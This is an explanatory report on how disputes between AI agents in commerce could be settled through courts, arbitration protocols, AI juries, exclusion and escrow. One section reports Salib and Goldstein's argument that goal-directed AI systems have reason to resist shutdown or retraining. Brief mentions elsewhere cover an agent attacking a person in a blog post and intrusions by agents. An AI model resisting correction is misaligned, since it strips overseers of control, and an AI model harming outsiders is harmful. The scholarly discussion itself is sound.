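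In late 2022 YouTube offered Content ID to just over 9,000 partners, mainly film studios and other large rightsholders. More than 2.5 million channels could use a simpler matching tool, and everyone else had to find copies themselves and report them through a web form. YouTube has reason to restrict access, since 6% of the requests made through the form in 2025 were probably false. But a photographer with a small business gets much less protection than a studio. A seller expelled from a marketplace is worse off, because it loses both its customers and its place to complain.

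An independent judge can have power if the party that controls the asset agrees to obey. Disputes over internet domain names have worked this way for more than 20 years. A trademark owner who thinks somebody has registered a name in bad faith can complain to an approved dispute service, whose panel decides the case. If the trademark owner wins, the company that manages the registration transfers or cancels the name unless the loser goes to court within ten business days. But the trademark owner chooses the service, so competing services have a reason to attract trademark owners.

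## Courts, arbitrators and protocols offered for disputes between agents

Platforms can settle disputes among their own users, but many agents deal with each other directly. If such a deal goes wrong and its terms name no other forum, the harmed deployer has to go to an ordinary court. Courts already hear these cases, while most of the alternatives that appeared in 2026 are standards, drafts or designs.

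### What an ordinary court would do

A court treats the deployer as the party to the case. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, also discuss the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had made deals at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them without asking anyone. B2C2, which had profited from the deals, sued and won. The majority decided what B2C2's program "knew" by asking what its programmer had known when he wrote it. One judge dissented. Blycha and colleagues argue that the majority's approach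 becomes harder to defend as agents do things nobody foresaw.

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman expect many such difficulties. According to AAA-ICDR's summary, their 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, predicts "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable" results if courts have to apply doctrines designed for people. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) lists some problems they discussed on its podcast. One is ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised deal after the fact. If the retailer's agent bought data from a seller it was supposed to avoid, and the retailer kept using the data, a court could hold the retailer to the purchase. Another is that one faulty agent can repeat the same error in thousands of transactions, which could lead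 to class actions.

McCormack's organisation sells arbitration, so it would benefit if companies came to distrust the courts. Hoffman also points out that courts have always adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about prevention. They argue that ordinary software design can control an agent in some respects better than the law controls a human one. For example, a server can refuse a request that an agent has no permission to make. That would prevent some disputes, but a server would deliver 2,000 false prices just as it would deliver true ones.

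### Should an AI system be able to sue?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, which are claims for harm that do not depend on a contract.

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with violent conflict between people and AI systems that have goals of their own. People can shut down or retrain such a system whenever they like, so it has a reason to resist before they do, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking first. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides make small trades that benefit both, and the prospect of more would give them a reason to keep the peace. Property rights would let the AI system keep what it earned, and tort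 claims would give it an alternative to self-help.

The usual objection to legal rights for AI is that they would blur human responsibility. Blycha and colleagues note that when the law treats a corporation as a person, it can still hold the people who run it responsible. An AI system has no body to imprison and usually no assets. If the data seller's agent were solely responsible for its own sales and had $20 in its account, the retailer could win $80 but collect only $20, and the company that profited would keep the rest. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Blycha and colleagues cite, describe two ways to avoid this. The law could tie every agent to a responsible human, or it could grant an agent legal personhood only if it has assets available to pay judgments.

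No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person. Wyoming lets a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group run partly through programs on a blockchain, register as a company, but the legal person is the organisation, not its software. Legal standing for agents would add little in disputes like the retailer's, since both agents have deployers that can sue. It would matter more if an agent had no deployer, or if its interests conflicted with its deployer's.

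### Proving what two agents agreed

On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, a free standard for recording the terms of an agent's purchase. Google, IBM and Circle are among its founding contributors. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how it works. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. It checks this against the fingerprint the seller quoted. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its own copy to show that those terms applied.

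The terms can also name a governing law and a forum for disputes. If the data seller promised that prices would be accurate on the day of delivery, the retailer could use the protocol to prove that promise. If the seller promised only a file of 10,000 prices, the protocol would prove that equally well, which would hurt the retailer's case. The protocol cannot show whether any price was false, and the AAA states that it does not make an agreement enforceable.

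The protocol mainly records what the parties agreed. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* treats such a record as only one layer of trust, alongside identity, authority and accountability. A white paper from the Legal Context Protocol likewise proposes combining several imperfect layers, as computer security does.

The AAA may gain business if sellers name it in their terms. But anyone can use the standard, the parties can choose another forum, and the founders intend to hand control to a neutral foundation.

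### A $400 dispute from filing to payment

Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, makes a more detailed proposal, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which specifies the messages, deadlines and fees for a dispute between two businesses. The protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. SwarmSync.AI, where Stone works, would choose the arbitrators.

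Under the protocol, software alone decides whether somebody altered a record or an agent exceeded a fixed limit, while arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough. Stone argues that a record of what an agent did cannot prove that the agent did what the customer wanted, and reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain-based court, are disputes over unclear instructions.

The retailer would have to prepare before it bought anything. It would sign a document accepting arbitration, and its order would list tests for the data. An outside payment company would then hold the $400 in escrow. After delivery, the dispute would proceed as follows:

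1. **Warning.** The retailer's agent can flag a problem, but only the retailer, or someone it has authorised, can file a claim. It has 72 hours to act on the flag.
2. **Filing.** The retailer pays 10% of the purchase price, or $40. The deadline for disputing a purchase of this size is also 72 hours.
3. **Appointment.** A random draw selects a panel from SwarmSync's list. Disputes over purchases of up to $1,000 go to AI arbitrators and larger ones to humans.
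4. **Evidence.** Each new item carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can quietly change the file. The limit is 20 files and 10 megabytes.
5. **Ruling.** The panel has four hours to release the money, refund it or split it. If it accepts that a fifth of the prices are false, it might award the retailer $80 and the seller $320.
6. **Appeal.** Either side has 12 hours to appeal, for a fee of $60. Five arbitrators hear the appeal, four of them must agree, and their decision is final.
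7. **Payment.** Software converts the ruling into an instruction, and the payment company divides the $400.

The whole process could finish within a week. But the 12-hour limit is risky for a small business, because a ruling on Friday evening could become final before anyone returned on Monday.

The retailer might not get that far. It discovered the false prices a few days after the sale, and if that was more than 72 hours after delivery, the seller would already have the money. The retailer's own tests could also block its claim, because an automatic test can count the prices but not check whether they are true. Under the draft, if a delivery passes every automatic test, the dispute is settled without arbitration. An order whose only test was "contains 10,000 prices" could therefore leave the retailer worse off than an order with no tests. The retailer could avoid this by marking the data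 as needing human review, but a dispute of this size would then, oddly, go to an AI panel.

The fees are another problem. The filing fee depends on the purchase price, not the amount in dispute, so the retailer would pay $40 to claim $80. It would get this back if it won, and the losing side would pay the arbitrators 2% of the price, or $8. But in Stone's example, a customer who recovers 70% of the price of a hotel booking still loses half the filing fee. If the retailer asked for the full $400 price and won $80, it might also lose $20 of its fee, leaving it with $60, or $52 if it had to pay the arbitrators too.

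Stone also suggests letting each business dispute at most 0.5% of its purchases from the last 30 days, to stop rich companies from harassing others with claims. Read literally, this rule would prevent a company that made fewer than 200 purchases in that period from filing at all.

The draft has conflicting rules for what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Under its table of settings, the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel. Holding the money is better, because a dishonest buyer could otherwise win by overloading the arbitrators with requests.

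Stone requires a 90-day trial before launch and limits the first version to businesses in the United States. The draft came from a brainstorming session by a panel of AI agents. One agent put the chance that a typical order would contain good enough tests at 35–45%, and another put it at 25%. Without good tests, most disputes would need arbitrators, which would make the system too expensive for purchases under $10.

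### Courts with AI jurors

Some blockchain projects would use a large group of validators instead of a small panel. The Internet Court has 1,001 AI validators and charges under $1.50, which is cheap enough for an $80 complaint. But if every validator examined the case, that price would allow less than 0.15 cents for each one's work.

A large jury can be very accurate if its members make independent mistakes. If 1,001 independent jurors are each right 60% of the time, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion. But if they all run on the same model and misread the same evidence, the jury is no better than one juror and is wrong 40% of the time. The number of validators is therefore less important than how different they are.

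There appears to be no public count of the cases the Internet Court has decided, or independent check of its rulings. Vaughn's (2026) account of the court in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* is also weak evidence, because the byline describes Vaughn as a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer. Until the court publishes its decisions, the main reason to use it is its price.

The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, was looking at ways to reverse disputed payments on Arc, its new blockchain. Somebody would still have to decide which payments to reverse. Cheap AI jurors could do this for small sums, but they would have the same problem with shared errors.

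*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a fuller system with separate branches to make rules, carry out work and judge disputes. Hard cases would go to a "Judicial DAO", a court run by a decentralised autonomous organisation. The court could have an offender's deposit confiscated or its payments suspended. This is a design, so it shows what such a court might look like but not whether anyone would use it. It comes from a foundation with its own blockchain token.

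### Exclusion until the offender makes amends

Blycha and colleagues' November 2026 proposal relies on the offender's trading partners instead of a court. Every agent would first be registered to a legal person, known to the registrar but not named in the public entry. Software at each company would check an agent's actions against its contracts before the actions took effect, and the two sides' records would go to a system that compares them.

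An agent that saw another break a rule would report it. Once the system verified the breach, every counterparty would reduce its dealings with the offender in proportion to the harm, and restore them when the offender made amends. A counterparty might, for example, lower the offender's spending limit or insist on inspecting goods before paying.

The model for this is Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, a hunting people of the Ituri forest in central Africa. A hunter named Cephu placed his net in front of everyone else's, so that the animals ran into it first. The others took back the meat and ignored him until evening, and even a young and undistinguished hunter refused him a seat. That night Cephu joined the band's singing and was accepted again. Critics say Turnbull idealised the BaMbuti, but Blycha and colleagues use the story only to illustrate a punishment that anyone can apply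 and that ends once the offender is reconciled.

The proposal resembles Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which one body classifies wrongs and everyone enforces its rulings. It improves on a permanent ban because the seller can recover its business by paying. But a proportionate reduction may be too small to make the seller pay. In the earlier example, the seller's future trade was worth $441. If its customers cut their business by 10% until it refunded the $80, it would lose only about $44 by never paying, so it would keep the money. They would have to cut their business by more than 18% to make a refund worthwhile.

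Verifying complaints is the harder problem. Comparing records can show that an agent spent more than its limit or that two companies applied different versions of a contract, but not that a price was false when both records show the same price. If such complaints can't be reliably verified, rivals could ruin an honest seller by making false reports together. Blycha and colleagues recognise this danger and want to measure it in simulations. They present exclusion as one untested option among many, and are still running a separate simulation of their wider system.

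### Can the winner collect?

Escrow is the simplest way to enforce a ruling, because the loser does not have to hand anything over. The protocol designed by Mohammadkhani and colleagues holds a buyer's money for a set time, then pays the seller on delivery or calculates a refund. They developed it for travel bookings, where the cancellation terms usually determine how much the customer gets back. Some agents already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, where every job is paid through one shared escrow contract that deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator.

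De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan stress that escrow only carries out a decision made elsewhere. It can also pay out only the money it holds. If the retailer lost $2,000 in sales by copying false prices, a $400 escrow could not cover the loss. A bond from the seller could cover more, but the seller would have to tie up that money for as long as customers might complain.

Contracts could also carry out a remedy automatically. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests this for failures that records can establish, but leaves the design to later work. It also warns that binding commitments can make threats more credible. A company could use the same technology to commit its agent to retaliating, which would deter some attacks but make any mistaken retaliation hard to stop.

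Bonds and exclusion depend on knowing who is behind an agent. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised. A register would help, since the registrar could refuse anyone whose earlier agents had been banned. That person might still form a new company, so the registrar would have to check who controls it.

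When the loser has money abroad and none in escrow, an arbitration award is easier to enforce than a court judgment. More than 170 countries have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A court can refuse if the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate, if one side could not present its case, or if a court in the country where the arbitration took place has set the award aside. The convention is useful for large claims but not for an $80 claim, because a foreign lawyer would charge far more than that to collect it.

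### May an AI decide?

The law on AI arbitrators is unsettled. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. The article raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect it if the award contained no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

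The decision is a warning to human arbitrators who let software do their work. It does not necessarily apply to parties who knowingly choose an AI judge, since they would be getting what they agreed to. But some laws do not allow that choice, such as French law, which requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be human. Courts in other countries may also refuse to enforce an award that a court has set aside, so a company with a large claim would be unwise to rely on an AI panel alone.

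The AAA has been more cautious. In late 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. This costs more than an AI panel, but a human is accountable for the result. Under Stone's protocol, the appeal in a $400 dispute goes to more AI arbitrators, and a human judge would see the case only if the loser went to court.

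Escrow changes who has to go to court. If the AI panel wrongly awards the seller all $400, the payment company sends the money, and the retailer must sue to recover the excess. Few businesses would sue over $80. A legally doubtful ruling can therefore be effective in practice for small claims, which makes the choice of arbitrators more important.

In Stone's protocol neither side can pick its arbitrators, but SwarmSync alone decides who is on the list of arbitrators. A seller might reasonably ask whether the company favours the buyers who bring it business. Buyers and sellers could each nominate half the list, much as the princes and cities of the Holy Roman Empire nominated candidates for the Imperial Chamber Court. Ruan concedes that more work is needed on when participants would accept a Judicial DAO's decisions. Publishing a random sample of rulings, reviewed by independent humans, would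 give participants some evidence for deciding whether to accept them.

### Harms that no contract covers

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so private forums work best for disputes between customers and suppliers and are much less useful to someone harmed by a stranger.

| Harm | Do the two sides usually have a contract? | Private forum |
|---|---|---|
| False data or unfinished work | Yes | The arbitrator or marketplace named in the terms |
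| Overuse of a website | Only if the agent's deployer accepted the site's terms | The forum named in those terms, if any |
| Defamation | Rarely | None, unless both sides agree to one afterwards |
| Intrusion by a stranger | No | None, unless both sides agree to one afterwards |

The volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post had no contract with its anonymous operator, and victims of an intrusion often have no contract with the attacker either. Even after they identify the attacker, it has little reason to accept an arbitrator unless it expects to do worse in court. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that if anything deals with harm to outsiders, it must be the ordinary law. That means lawsuits, prosecutions and government action such as California's case against OpenAI.

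Domain name registration offers a model for a partial solution. Everyone who registers a name must agree to answer complaints from trademark owners, including strangers. Cloud companies could similarly require anyone who rents their computers to run agents to accept claims from outsiders and post a bond. A victim would then need to identify only the cloud company, which would know its customer. This would not catch attackers who run agents on their own computers or on hijacked machines, and a claim over a hijacked machine might fall on the victim of the hijacking.
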